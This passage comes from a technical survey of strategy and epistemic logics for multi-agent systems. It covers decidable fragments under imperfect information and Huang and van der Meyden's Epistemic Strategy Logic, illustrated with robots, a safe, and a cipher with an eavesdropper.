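The Turing machine construction depends on two conditions: two agents each see something the other does not, and agent 3 makes hidden choices that keep lengthening the chain. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic*, name two traditional ways to make the problem easier. Imposing a hierarchy on what agents observe rules out the first condition, and making all actions public rules out the second.

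Suppose agent 2 sees everything that agent 1 sees, and perhaps more. Then any two histories that look the same to agent 2 also look the same to agent 1. A chain that alternates between the agents therefore stays within the set of histories that agent 1 considers possible, and it cannot carry information from one cell of a tape to the next.

Berthon and colleagues apply this idea to Strategy Logic. In their logic SL_ii, each strategy quantifier specifies an observation, so ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ᵒφ means that there is a strategy x based on observation o such that φ holds. This also avoids an oddity of SLK, where an otherwise redundant binding can change which strategies x may stand for. A model and a formula form a hierarchical instance if every strategy quantifier nested inside another has an observation at least as fine as the outer one's. Model checking is undecidable for SL_ii in general but decidable for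 hierarchical instances.

The algorithm represents a strategy by labelling the tree of all histories with actions, where histories that look the same must have the same label. It then uses tree automata, finite machines that read infinite trees, to handle the quantifiers from the inside out. After handling the innermost strategy, it can discard the details that no outer strategy can depend on. If an outer strategy could depend on something that an inner one could not, the algorithm would discard information it still needed. Each such operation can make the automaton exponentially larger. Berthon and colleagues measure how many a formula requires by its "simulation depth", and prove that formulas of depth at most k require a tower of k + 1 exponentials in the worst case.

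One of their examples that meets the condition is a computer system with security levels, where each level gives access to everything visible at the levels below it. An agent starts at the lowest level and may gain access to higher ones. The formula is true if the agent can reach its goal, possibly by first moving to a higher level and then using what it sees there. Each successive strategy in the formula is based on more information than the one before.

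Their counterexample is a controller that loses a sensor and must switch to a strategy that uses the remaining ones. The new strategy uses less information, so the instance is not hierarchical. The two robots on the circular track also fail the condition, since robot 1 sees only colour and robot 2 senses only texture. If robot 2 could also see colour, the condition would hold for a formula that quantifies over robot 1's strategy before robot 2's.

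The definitions so far record only what agents observe, so they do not require agents to remember their own actions. If agents do remember them, the condition becomes stricter, because a better-informed agent must also observe every action of a less-informed one. Otherwise, the less-informed agent would remember something that the other does not know.

An algorithm can decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists in games with hierarchical information if all strategies are deterministic. The formula for an equilibrium seems to break the hierarchy, because everyone's strategies are chosen first and then each agent, including the least informed, may switch to another. But the formula can be made to fit the hierarchy by letting the agent who switches see everything. This doesn't change the answer, because the other agents' strategies are fixed, so the switch leads to one particular run, and the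 agent could have planned its actions along that run in advance.

*Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves a more general theorem that transfers decidability results for classes of games with imperfect information, including those with hierarchical observation, to model checking ATL\*. Letting the members of a team pool what they see before every move also eliminates incomparable observations. Belardinelli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ATL with such "communicating coalitions" is decidable, although also non-elementary.

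### Adding knowledge and changing observations

Maubert and Murano add knowledge operators to SL_ii. In their logic, an agent that adopts a strategy based on observation o also starts to observe the system through o. Its knowledge depends on everything it has observed so far. It cannot distinguish two histories if, at each moment, they look the same under every observation it had at that moment. For example, an agent that receives a new security clearance keeps what it learned earlier and adds what it can now see.

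Model checking is again decidable for hierarchical instances, but with a further condition on knowledge. A formula K_aφ may not depend on strategies that the formula chose outside K_a. This rules out

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ᵒ(a, x)K_aA○p,

where A ranges over the runs in which a follows x. It allows ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ᵒ(a, x)K_a(a, ?)A○p, where (a, ?) releases a from its strategy before A applies. The condition ensures that the truth of K_aφ depends only on the history, so the algorithm can evaluate it without knowing which strategies are in play. To do so, it uses finite trees that record what an agent considers possible, what it thinks other agents consider possible, and so on to a fixed depth. The complexity is non-elementary.

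This is enough for distributed synthesis with goals about knowledge, provided that agents do not take one another's strategies into account when they reason. If they do, the problem is undecidable even for hierarchical systems. The decidable fragment also excludes two important cases: the de re formula for the coded door, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩K_i(i, x)○open, and a robot that loses a sensor and must choose a new strategy. Maubert and Murano mention such robots as a reason to let observations change, and their logic can describe them, but their algorithm only covers new strategies based on at least as much information as the old ones.

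### Systems whose actions are all public

Belardinelli and colleagues restrict hidden actions instead of ordering the agents' observations. A system has only public actions if, for every agent i, whenever states s and t look the same to i and J and J′ are different joint actions, the state that follows s under J and the state that follows t under J′ look different to i. The easiest way to ensure this is to record the last joint action in the state and let every agent see it.

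Two histories can then look the same to an agent only if they contain the same sequence of actions. In these models, the initial state and the sequence of joint actions determine everything that happens, so an agent can be uncertain only about the initial state. No chain can therefore have more members than there are initial states. In the Turing machine construction, by contrast, agent 3's choices between waiting and stopping are partly hidden from the other two agents and create new uncertainty at every step.

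For each subformula and each initial state, the algorithm builds a finite automaton that reads a sequence of joint actions and accepts it if the subformula is true afterwards. To evaluate K_iφ, it runs the automata for φ from all initial states in parallel and drops an initial state as soon as agent i would have noticed a difference. A tree automaton then decides whether a team has suitable strategies. For a fixed number of agents, model checking ATL\* with individual, distributed and common knowledge takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for ATL\* with perfect information. The result holds for both objective and subjective ability. If a team has a successful strategy, it also has one that needs only finite memory.

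Battleships meets the condition. Players place their ships secretly at the start, then announce every shot and every hit. Bridge and poker also meet it if the order of the deck is part of the initial state. None of these games is hierarchical, since each player has information that the others lack. The two robots fail the condition because, when the carriage is at position 0 and robot 1 waits, robot 1 sees red next whether or not robot 2 pushes. They would meet it if each robot had a lamp that showed its last action to both of them. Posts on a social network are public too, but readers do not follow them step by step, so Belardinelli and colleagues exclude social media from their synchronous model.

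The other main example from Belardinelli and colleagues, the muddy children puzzle, needs a correction. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead except its own. At each step, their father says either that at least one of them is muddy or that none is. They report that the father has a strategy by which every child eventually knows whether it is muddy: at step n, he says that at least one is muddy exactly when the nth child is. But under their definitions he has no such strategy, because K_i ranges over all histories of the model, including those in which he does not use this code. He could have said the same words if the child's forehead had been clean, so the child would have to know his strategy to learn anything from them. The error does not affect the decidability proof.

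Later work relaxes the restriction on actions or uses richer languages. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* covers a version of Strategy Logic with knowledge, for which model checking is decidable but non-elementary, and uses secret sharing among selfish agents as its example. *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) extends decidability to systems with a limited amount of private action. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* presents a decidable class in which processes can share data privately, to analyse attacks by colluding agents.

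### Limits on the strategies themselves

If a system meets neither condition, one can limit the agents' memory. A strategy with k memory states specifies which action to take and which memory state to enter next for each combination of memory state and observation. Two memory states are enough at the two-press door. The agent presses 0 in the first state, moves to the second, and then presses 1. For any fixed k there are finitely many such strategies, so an algorithm can try them all, but the number grows quickly with k. The agent with 5 observations and 2 actions from the first section has 32 deterministic strategies with one memory state, 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 with two, and 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, with three.

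The memory bound has to be fixed in advance. Belardinelli and colleagues note that the problem remains undecidable if strategies may use any finite amount of memory. One can test all strategies with one memory state, then all those with two, and so on. This search finds a successful strategy if one exists, but otherwise it never ends.

Bounded memory is more useful for proving that agents can do something than for proving that they cannot. A receiver that can obtain a message with two memory states can also do so with perfect recall, but an eavesdropper that cannot learn a secret with two memory states might still learn it with three. *Multi-valued Logics and Abstractions for the Verification of Strategic Properties in MAS* (Belardinelli, 2020) therefore combines bounded memory with a third truth value, "undefined", to approximate perfect recall. *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying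 Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone) also uses three truth values, but it replaces the model with a simpler one in which agents have perfect information. A property that is true or false in the simpler model has the same value in the original, while a property that is undefined in the simpler model could be either true or false in the original.

Another option is to limit the length of a strategy's description. Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano studied such "natural" strategies under imperfect information in 2019. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. For the two-press door, the list could be "if you have already pressed a button, press 1; otherwise, press 0". Limiting the total length of the list again leaves finitely many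 strategies to test, even if the conditions can refer to the past. This limit suits questions about people, such as whether a voter can cast a secret ballot by following a short set of instructions. It suits questions about attackers less well, because they can run programs of any length.

### Imperfect information as a comparison between runs

Uniformity is a condition on pairs of histories, so no single run can violate it. Properties that compare several runs are called hyperproperties. They include many security requirements, such as the requirement that two runs which differ only in their secret inputs look the same to an outsider. In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (October 2025), Beutner and Finkbeiner proved that the model checking problems for SL_ii and HyperSL, a logic for hyperproperties, reduce to each other, with one restriction on the formulas.

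All strategies in HyperSL have perfect information, but its formulas can refer to several runs at once. With two agents, for example,

∃x ∀y ∀z (¬g_π₂ U g_π₁) [π₁ : (x, z), π₂ : (y, z)]

means that agent 1 has a strategy x that reaches the goal g no later than any other strategy y would against the same opponent z. Here π₁ is the run in which the agents follow x and z, π₂ is the run in which they follow y and z, and g_π₁ means that g is true on π₁.

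To translate from SL_ii to HyperSL, Beutner and Finkbeiner first change the model so that every state has a unique label and records the last joint action. They then express uniformity as a formula ii_o(x). It considers every pair of runs in which the same agent follows x and the others do anything, and requires the agent's next actions to match for as long as the two runs look the same under o. The quantifiers become:

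- ∃xᵒφ: ∃x (ii_o(x) ∧ φ)
- ∀xᵒφ: ∀x (ii_o(x) → φ)

The translated formula is only polynomially longer, although in the worst case it has to list every pair of states that look the same.

The opposite translation uses imperfect information to keep runs separate. If a HyperSL formula compares two runs, the new model consists of two copies of the old one running in parallel, with separate agents for each copy. A strategy for one copy cannot depend on what happens in the other. Each strategy variable x becomes two variables, one per copy, and an additional formula requires them to prescribe the same action whenever the two copies have had the same history. The formula again grows only polynomially, but a model with n states becomes one with up to nᵏ states if the formula compares k runs. The carriage has 3 positions, so comparing two runs takes 9 states and comparing five takes 243, not counting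 the additional states that record actions.

Model checking is undecidable for both logics, so the translations alone do not provide an algorithm, but they let researchers transfer tools and decidable cases from one logic to the other. Beutner and Finkbeiner leave open whether the known decidable fragments of HyperSL correspond to useful classes of SL_ii problems.

Under this restriction, no strategy quantifier or binding may appear inside a temporal operator. The formulas for distributed synthesis and for the existence of a Nash equilibrium with LTL goals satisfy it, since all their strategy quantifiers and bindings come before the temporal operators. The examples of the promoted agent and the lost sensor violate it, because in both the agent chooses a new strategy while the system is running.

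## Strategies written into the global state, 2014–2018

The muddy children could decode their father's announcements only if they knew which strategy he was following. ATEL and most of its successors cannot express this condition. They use strategies to generate runs, but the runs are sequences of states that do not record which strategies generated them. A formula evaluated at a point in a run therefore cannot express whether agent i knows which strategy agent j is using. Huang and van der Meyden made this expressible by storing every agent's strategy in the global state, alongside the agents' observations.

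The first version of the logic, in *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014), has no variables. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic (Extended Abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) adds variables to form ESL, and a journal article with full proofs followed in 2018.

### Building the strategy space

The construction starts from an environment E and a set Σ of joint strategies, for example all the uniform ones. A global state consists of a state of the environment, a local state for each agent, and a strategy for each agent. Each component has an index: e for the environment state, i for agent i's local state, and σ(i) for agent i's strategy. So r_σ(i)(m) is the strategy that i is using at the point (r, m). The strategy space contains every run r that meets four conditions, for all agents i and times m:

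- r_e(0) is an initial state of E, and the agents' strategies at time 0 together form a member of Σ.
- r_i(m) = O_i(r_e(m)), so each agent's local state is its current observation.
- E allows the step from r_e(m) to r_e(m+1) under some joint action in which every agent does something that its strategy permits in r_e(m).
- r_σ(i)(m+1) = r_σ(i)(m), so nobody changes strategy during a run.

Suppose the carriage on the circular track starts at position 0, and Σ contains the sixteen pairs of deterministic uniform strategies. If robot 1 pushes on red and waits on blue, while robot 2 always waits, the global state at time 0 consists of position 0, the observations "red" and "rough", and these two strategies. Robot 1 pushes alone, so at time 1 the position is 1, the observations are "blue" and "rough", and the strategies are unchanged. Both robots wait from then on, so the global state stays the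 same.

Three positions and sixteen pairs of strategies give 48 combinations, but only 28 occur in the strategy space. For instance, if both robots always wait, the carriage never leaves position 0, so no global state combines those strategies with position 1 or 2. The missing combinations cause a difficulty later.

### Knowledge with and without strategies

In ESL, σ(i) can appear in a knowledge operator wherever an agent's name can. It has no actions, and its local state is i's strategy. D_Gφ is true at a point if φ is true at every point that agrees with it on all the components in G. Since σ(i) is not an agent in the ordinary sense, Huang and van der Meyden suggest reading D_Gφ as "φ is deducible from the components in G". If G is empty, there is nothing to agree on, so D_∅φ means φ is true at every point of the system.

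This gives several kinds of knowledge for the same agent. K_i, which is short for D_{i}, covers what i can deduce from its observation alone. D_{i,σ(i)} also takes i's own strategy into account, and D_{i,σ(i),σ(j)} adds the strategy of j. In the run just described, robot 1 can deduce the following at time 0:

| Operator | The carriage is at position 0 | The carriage will be at position 1 next |
|---|---|---|
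| K_1 | no | no |
| D_{1,σ(1)} | yes | no |
| D_{1,σ(1),σ(2)} | yes | yes |

Robot 1 sees red, which it would also see at position 2. The carriage can get to position 2 if robot 1 waits on red and robot 2 pushes, and K_1 does not exclude this. But if robot 1 takes into account its own strategy of pushing on red and waiting on blue, it can work out that the carriage never reaches position 2. If robot 2 pushes on a rough floor, the carriage stays at 0. If it waits, the carriage moves to 1, where the floor is also rough, and both robots wait. To predict the next position, robot 1 must also know whether robot 2 pushes or waits on a rough floor.

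K_1 leaves out robot 1's own strategy because an agent's local state contains only its observation, while its strategy is a separate component of the global state. K_i therefore also ranges over runs in which i follows other strategies, which is useful for reasoning about what i could do instead. D_{i,σ(i)} is usually the better choice for reasoning about what i can work out while carrying out a plan. For example, an attacker who copies data into its own memory must take its own strategy into account to distinguish a value it stole from one it wrote there itself.

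The specifier thus decides for each operator whose strategies an agent takes into account. In the later logic of Sierra Miranda and Studer, the state itself records which agents are informed of whose strategies.

### Variables for global states

The full syntax of ESL is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | Aφ | ○φ | φ U φ | ∃x φ | e_i(x) | D_Gφ | C_Gφ

where i can be any index, including e and σ(j), and G can be any set of indices. Most of this is the temporal epistemic logic of the first section. The additions are ∃x and e_i(x). (The e in e_i(x) stands for "equal" and has nothing to do with the index e.) A variable stands for an entire global state, and a context Γ records which one. The two new clauses are:

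- Γ, (r, m) ⊨ ∃x φ if and only if φ is true at (r, m) when x stands for some global state that occurs in the system.
- Γ, (r, m) ⊨ e_i(x) if and only if r_i(m) = Γ(x)_i, so component i is the same at the current point as in x.

The quantifier does not move the evaluation to another point. It only picks a global state for comparison, and a formula often uses just one component of it. For example, e_σ(j)(x) means that j is now using the strategy that it has in x. Huang and van der Meyden can therefore express that i knows which strategy j is using:

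∃x (e_σ(j)(x) ∧ K_i e_σ(j)(x)).

The first part makes x a global state in which j has its actual strategy. The second part requires j to have that same strategy at every point that i considers possible.

This condition is demanding because a strategy covers every situation, and two strategies count as different even if they differ only in situations that never arise. When the carriage reaches position 1, robot 1 sees blue. If it takes its own strategy into account, it can deduce that robot 2 waits on a rough floor. But the carriage never reaches the smooth floor at position 2, so robot 1 never learns what robot 2 would do on a smooth floor, and two of robot 2's four strategies always remain possible.

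In principle, the new constructs make most of the knowledge operators redundant. If e_G(x) means that all the components in G are the same as in x, then D_Gφ is equivalent to

∃x (e_G(x) ∧ D_∅(e_G(x) → φ)).

Huang and van der Meyden keep D_G because it is much shorter. They introduced variables to express what a group would commonly know if it took a given strategy into account, which the first version could not do. With a variable, C_G(e_σ(j)(x) → φ) means that it is common knowledge in G that φ holds if j is using the strategy it has in x. Adding σ(j) to the group in C_G does not achieve this, because common knowledge follows chains in which each step has to preserve only one component, so a step that preserves i's observation may change j's strategy. Adding variables makes model checking harder.

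### A cipher and an eavesdropper

Huang and van der Meyden demonstrate the effect of σ(i) with a one-bit cipher. A sender HS holds a secret bit s. An encrypting agent Cr sees s and a key bit k, and sends a bit c over an open channel. Cr can choose c to be either s ⊕ k or s ⊕ k̄, where ⊕ is exclusive or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they are equal) and k̄ is the opposite of k. The receiver HR sees k and c, while the eavesdropper Lo sees only c. The channel is initially empty, and only Cr has a choice of action.

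An honest strategy for Cr is to send s ⊕ k every time. A leaky strategy is to send s ⊕ k when k is 0 and s ⊕ k̄ when k is 1. Both are uniform because Cr sees the key.

| s | k | Channel under the honest strategy | Channel under the leaky strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | s ⊕ k = 0 | s ⊕ k = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | s ⊕ k = 1 | s ⊕ k̄ = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | s ⊕ k = 1 | s ⊕ k = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | s ⊕ k = 0 | s ⊕ k̄ = 1 |

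The cipher should satisfy two formulas:

- □¬∃x K_Lo ¬e_HS(x): Lo can never rule out any local state of the sender, and so any value of s.
- ◇∃x K_HR e_HS(x): the receiver eventually knows the sender's local state, and so the value of s.

Suppose first that Σ contains only the honest strategy, which makes it common knowledge that Cr is honest. If Lo sees 0, then s and k are equal, and if it sees 1, they differ. In either case s could be 0 or 1, so Lo learns nothing about it. The receiver recovers s by computing c ⊕ k, and both formulas are true.

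If Σ contains only the leaky strategy, the channel carries s itself, so the receiver and Lo both learn it.

When Σ contains all of Cr's uniform strategies, Lo can never rule out that Cr is honest, so it learns nothing, even in runs where the channel carries s. But an eavesdropper who knows that Cr is using the leaky strategy can read the secret off the channel. In the logic, K_Lo describes what Lo knows without this information, and D_{Lo,σ(Cr)} describes what it knows with it. The table shows who learns s in this system and includes a strategy that always permits both actions.

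| What Cr does | Lo | Lo, knowing Cr's strategy | Receiver | Receiver, knowing Cr's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strategy | no | no | no | yes |
| Leaky strategy | no | yes | no | yes |
| Either action, at random | no | no | no | no |

Huang and van der Meyden discuss only the eavesdropper in this system, but under the definitions the receiver also learns nothing about s unless it knows Cr's strategy. For example, if k and c are both 0, then s is 0 if Cr sent s ⊕ k, and 1 if Cr sent s ⊕ k̄. A realistic specification would therefore use D_{HR,σ(Cr)} for the receiver, which assumes that the receiver knows which cipher is in use.

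Cr has four possible observations and two actions, so it has sixteen deterministic uniform strategies. If everyone knows which strategy Cr is using, only "always send s ⊕ k" and "always send s ⊕ k̄" ensure that the receiver learns s and Lo learns nothing.

### Nondeducibility on strategies

Huang and van der Meyden suggest that an eavesdropper might know the encrypting agent's strategy because the eavesdropper planted a virus in the system, in which case the leaky strategy is the virus's program. Their example follows Wittbold and Johnson's argument in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990) against nondeducibility, an earlier definition of security.

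The earlier definition goes back to Sutherland in 1986. As *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill 2018, first published in 2008) describes it, a system is secure if the states of its classified and unclassified users are independent, so that an unclassified user can never rule out any classified state. The formula for Lo in the cipher example expresses this condition. Standard temporal epistemic logic can express it for one known system by listing all the sender's local states, but no single formula without variables works for every system.

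Halpern and O'Neill also warn that the requirement can be too strong when agents have clocks. An unclassified user who knows the time can rule out every classified state from a different time without learning any secrets. The cipher avoids this problem because the sender's local state is just s, which never changes.

Wittbold and Johnson objected that the definition can also be too weak. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, present the pair's counterexample with a high-security agent H and a low-security agent L. H sees a random bit and then performs action 0 or 1. L next sees the exclusive or of the random bit and H's action. Whatever L sees, H may have performed either action, so L can deduce nothing about what H did. But suppose H is a Trojan horse sending L a bit b. H performs action b if the random bit is 0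 and the opposite action if it is 1, so L always sees b. By repeating this, H can send a message of any length in plain text.

Wittbold and Johnson therefore proposed nondeducibility on strategies, which requires every low-level view to be compatible with every high-level strategy. In the version of Cassez and colleagues, a strategy π for H maps everything H has seen and done so far to its next action. Let view_L(π) be the set of all sequences of observations and actions that L can experience when H follows π. The system is secure if

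view_L(π₁) = view_L(π₂) for all strategies π₁ and π₂ of H.

The counterexample fails this test because what L sees depends on whether H follows the strategy for sending 0 or the one for sending 1. The new definition is strictly stronger than the requirement that L learn nothing about H's actions, because H's strategies include those that perform a fixed sequence of actions whatever H sees. In asynchronous systems, where L may not know how many actions H has performed, the two requirements are equivalent.

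In ESL, with Hi for the high-level agent, nondeducibility on strategies becomes

D_∅ ∀x ¬K_Lo ¬e_σ(Hi)(x).

D_∅ covers every point of the system, and thus everything Lo might see. ∀x ranges over all global states, and thus over all of Hi's strategies. The rest of the formula means that Lo considers it possible that Hi's strategy is the one in x. ATEL cannot express this, because its formulas cannot refer to what one agent can deduce about another's strategy.

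The cipher fails this test when Cr takes the role of Hi and Σ contains all of Cr's uniform strategies. One of Cr's strategies is to choose whichever action puts a 1 on the channel. If Lo sees a 0, it can rule this strategy out, so the formula is false. The test detects that Cr could send Lo a message of its choice, which the formula for ordinary nondeducibility does not detect.

Unlike Wittbold and Johnson's definition, the ESL formula covers only what Lo sees at a single moment, because ESL's agents have no memory. Huang and van der Meyden acknowledge that perfect recall would be more appropriate for security. If the formula is false, the leak is real, since memory would only help Lo. But a system that satisfies the formula might still leak to an eavesdropper with memory. Cassez and colleagues show that the version with memory can be checked for finite systems with two agents, but the problem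 is EXPSPACE-complete.

### The case for the design

Huang and van der Meyden argue that so many separate logics for knowledge and strategies were unnecessary. Many earlier operators combine several ideas, such as whether a strategy exists, who knows that it works, and how they pool their knowledge. ESL expresses these ideas separately and lets formulas combine them, which is enough to translate many of the older operators. It also evaluates formulas at ordinary points, so it does not need the sets of states that constructive knowledge requires.

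Huang and van der Meyden present the new indices as a small change to standard temporal epistemic logic, and credit Halpern and O'Neill with already using models that contain strategies. Halpern and O'Neill also observe that one can define a new agent from any function on global states, with the function's value as the agent's local state. The agent σ(i) is defined this way from the function that returns i's strategy. Huang and van der Meyden's contribution was to let formulas refer to such agents and include them in groups.

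Another argument for ESL's design is that K_j keeps the same meaning throughout a formula. Suppose one added knowledge operators to CATL, which evaluates C_i(σ, φ) by deleting all transitions in which i departs from σ. A K_j outside C_i would then describe an agent who may not know that i is following σ, while a K_j inside would describe one who does know, because the model no longer contains the alternatives. So CATL could not express what j would know if i committed to σ without telling j. ESL can express both kinds of knowledge under the same supposition, using K_j for the uninformed agent and D_{j,σ(i)} for the informed one.

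### States that a new strategy cannot reach

Fixing each strategy for an entire run makes the strategy easy to refer to, but conflicts with how ATL treats ability. In ATL, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ can be true midway through a run because of a strategy that i would adopt only at that moment, whereas in the strategy space i can never switch strategies. To express the same ability, an ESL formula has to refer to another point with the same environment state, at which i has been following the new strategy all along. Such a point may not exist, because the new strategy might never have led to that state.

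In the two-press door example, a memoryless agent that has reached state b has the objective ability to open the door, because "always press 1" works from there. But if the run starts in a, an agent that always presses 1 locks the door immediately and never reaches b. So at every point of the strategy space with environment state b, the agent's strategy permits pressing 0, and no such strategy guarantees that the door opens. Searching these points would lead to the wrong conclusion that the agent cannot open the door from b.

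Huang and van der Meyden solve this by making every state of the environment initial when they translate ATL and ATEL. A run can then start in b with the strategy "always press 1", which gives the right answer. This also fits the models of ATL and ATEL, which have no initial states. In those models, knowledge operators range over all states that look the same to an agent, reachable or not.

However, the change also affects what agents know, so it is unsuitable for analysing a protocol. The cipher has twelve states, and only the four with an empty channel are initial. If all twelve were initial, the channel could contain either bit at time 0, whatever s and k were and whatever strategy Cr had. Lo and the receiver have neither memory nor a clock, so they could never tell whether the bit they see came from Cr or was there from the start. Neither would learn s, even if they knew that Cr was using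 the leaky strategy. The formula for nondeducibility on strategies would then be true, and the cipher would pass the test only because of the added initial states. Huang and van der Meyden make this change only in their translations and keep the original initial states in the cipher example.

They also doubt that the device would work for agents with perfect recall. A memoryless agent in b is in the same local state whether it has just arrived or started there, so restarting the run changes nothing from its point of view. An agent with perfect recall has two observations in its history if it arrived from a, but only one if it started in b. Restarting the run would therefore erase information that the agent's knowledge and later choices may depend on.

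An alternative is to look for a strategy that repeats the agent's past actions and changes its plan only from now on, such as "press 0 first, then 1" at the door. Σ would then have to contain all the necessary combinations of old and new strategies, and the knowledge operators would still range over histories in which the agent had acted differently. Huang and van der Meyden leave the question open. They do not pursue a perfect-recall version of ESL because model checking for it would be undecidable.

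## What the state-based encoding can and cannot express

Once every state of the environment is initial, ESL needs no separate operator for ability, because knowledge operators can do the same work. Huang and van der Meyden translate ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ as

¬K_e ¬D_{e}∪σ(G) φ,

where σ(G) contains σ(i) for every member i of G. K_e describes the knowledge of an imaginary observer who sees the full state of the environment but not the agents' strategies. So ¬K_e¬ψ means that ψ is true at some point with the current environment state, where the agents may be following other strategies. D_{e}∪σ(G) φ requires φ at every point with this environment state and these strategies for G. One can read the formula aloud as "switch strategies while keeping the state, then hold G's strategies fixed". The switch corresponds to "G has a strategy", and the second operator covers whatever the other agents might do.

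For example, at state b of the two-press door, the switch leads to a run that starts in b with "always press 1", so the translation of ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open is true at b.

With a variable, one can also write ∃x K_e(e_σ(G)(x) → φ). If only a is initial, both versions fail at b. The first is false for ◇open, because the switch has no suitable point to lead to. The second is true for any φ, even a contradiction, because x can be a global state with "always press 1", which makes the implication vacuously true.

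### What the opponents may do

In ATL, the agents outside G may do anything, including acting differently on two visits to the same state. In a strategy space, every agent follows one memoryless strategy for the whole run. If these strategies must also be deterministic, no agent can vary its action in this way, so the strategy space excludes some runs that ATL allows.

Take an alarm with two states, silent and ringing. Agent j can press a button or wait, and once j presses, the alarm rings forever. Agent i can only watch. The formula

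⟨⟨i⟩⟩(○silent → □silent)

means that if the alarm survives one step in silence, it stays silent forever. This is false if j may do anything, since j can wait once and then press. But a deterministic memoryless j either presses in the silent state, so that the alarm rings at once, or waits there forever. Both kinds of run satisfy the goal, so the translated formula is true. The run that would refute it, "silent, silent, ringing", does not exist in the strategy space.

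This goal combines two temporal operators, which ATL\* allows and ATL does not. For plain ATL formulas, the missing runs do not affect the result if the opponents see the whole state, because any run that violates a goal with a single temporal operator can be replaced by another violating run in which no agent takes two different actions in the same state. With less informed opponents, such as the burglar at the two-press door, the encoding can give the wrong result even for plain ATL formulas.

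To fix this, Huang and van der Meyden add a "random" strategy, which permits every action in every state and involves no probabilities. If α is a strategy for a group, its completion comp(α) is the joint strategy in which the group follows α and everyone else follows the random strategy. For a set Δ of group strategies, comp(Δ) contains the completion of each strategy in Δ. This larger strategy space includes the alarm's missing run. The random strategy is uniform, so the set of all uniform strategies already contains it, and it needs to be added only when strategies are restricted to deterministic ones.

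The translation of ATEL replaces only ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ and keeps the operators K_i, D_G and C_G. The theorem that justifies it assumes that all states of the environment are initial and that Δ is both restrictable and extendable. Under these assumptions, an ATEL formula is true at state s, with strategies from Δ, if and only if its translation is true at every point of the strategy space for comp(Δ) whose environment state is s. This is equivalent to the translation being true at some such point, because the truth of a translated formula depends only on the environment state.

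"Restrictable" means that if Δ contains a strategy for a group, it also contains the part of that strategy for any subgroup. If Δ contained a strategy for agents 1 and 2 together but none for agent 1 alone, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○true would be false for lack of a strategy, while its translation would be true. "Extendable" means that any strategy in Δ for a group is part of some strategy in Δ for each larger group. If Δ contained strategies for 1 and for 2 but none for the pair, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩○true would likewise be false while its translation would be true. The journal article lists only restrictability in its theorem for ATEL, but the proof builds on the theorem for ATL, which uses both conditions. Huang and van der Meyden's conference paper lists both.

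The conditions are mild. They hold for the set of all uniform group strategies and for the set of strategies in which at most k agents deviate from a prescribed protocol, a common assumption in the study of fault tolerance. Huang and van der Meyden also defend the reading without the random strategy, in which opponents must choose from Δ like everyone else. They consider it more natural when competing agents all face the same limits. In ATL's original setting, with perfect information and perfect recall, the two readings agree because every behaviour matches some strategy.

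### Leaving opponents without a strategy

He and colleagues solve the same problem in Strategy Logic by giving opponents no strategy at all. In SLK_p, unlike SLK, an assignment may be partial, and the path quantifiers A and E range over all runs compatible with the strategies that agents do have. He and colleagues call this partial binding. In a system with agents 1, 2 and 3, objective and subjective ability for the coalition of 1 and 2 become:

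- Objective: (1, ?)(2, ?)(3, ?)⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, x)(2, y) A φ
- Subjective: (1, ?)(2, ?)(3, ?)⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, x)(2, y) E_{1,2} A φ

Agent 3 has no strategy when A applies, so it may do anything. In the subjective version, E_{1,2} means "both 1 and 2 know". It comes after the choice of strategies, so the same pair of strategies must work in every state that either agent considers possible. Both formulas begin by releasing all agents because the formulas may occur inside other ability operators. Without the release, agent 3 would still be following any strategy that an outer operator had given it.

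Knight and Maubert's *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) evaluated temporal formulas under partial assignments before SLK_p did. In that logic, releasing an agent is only a convenience, since every formula has an equivalent in ordinary Strategy Logic. Quantifying over all the opponent's strategies covers everything the opponent might do if strategies can depend on the whole history, but not if they must be memoryless, as the alarm example shows. With memoryless strategies, partial binding therefore covers behaviour that such a quantifier misses.

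### Keeping and changing strategies

ESL can make each ability operator revocable or irrevocable separately. Consider again the safe that opens only when A and B both turn their keys, and the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□(p ∧ ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩◇q), where p means "locked" and q means "open". Its two readings are:

- Revocable: ¬K_e¬D_{e,σ(A)} □(p ∧ ¬**K_e**¬D_{e,σ(A),σ(B)} ◇q)
- Irrevocable: ¬K_e¬D_{e,σ(A)} □(p ∧ ¬**D_{e,σ(A)}**¬D_{e,σ(A),σ(B)} ◇q)

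The revocable and irrevocable versions differ only in the operator in bold. K_e lets everyone change strategy, so the revocable version is true of the safe. The irrevocable version is false because D_{e,σ(A)} lets everyone except A change strategy.

Strategy contexts follow the same pattern. If the agents in G already have strategies and the formula gives new ones to H, the translation is

¬D_{e}∪σ(G∖H) ¬D_{e}∪σ(G∪H) φ.

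The first operator keeps the strategies of the agents in G who are not in H, and the second fixes the old and new strategies together. This is only a sketch of a translation, because the original logic of contexts assumes perfect recall.

ESL can also express combinations that ATL cannot. For the railway crossing, a designer might want a joint plan that allows the train to get through, and in which the controller's part alone prevents collisions:

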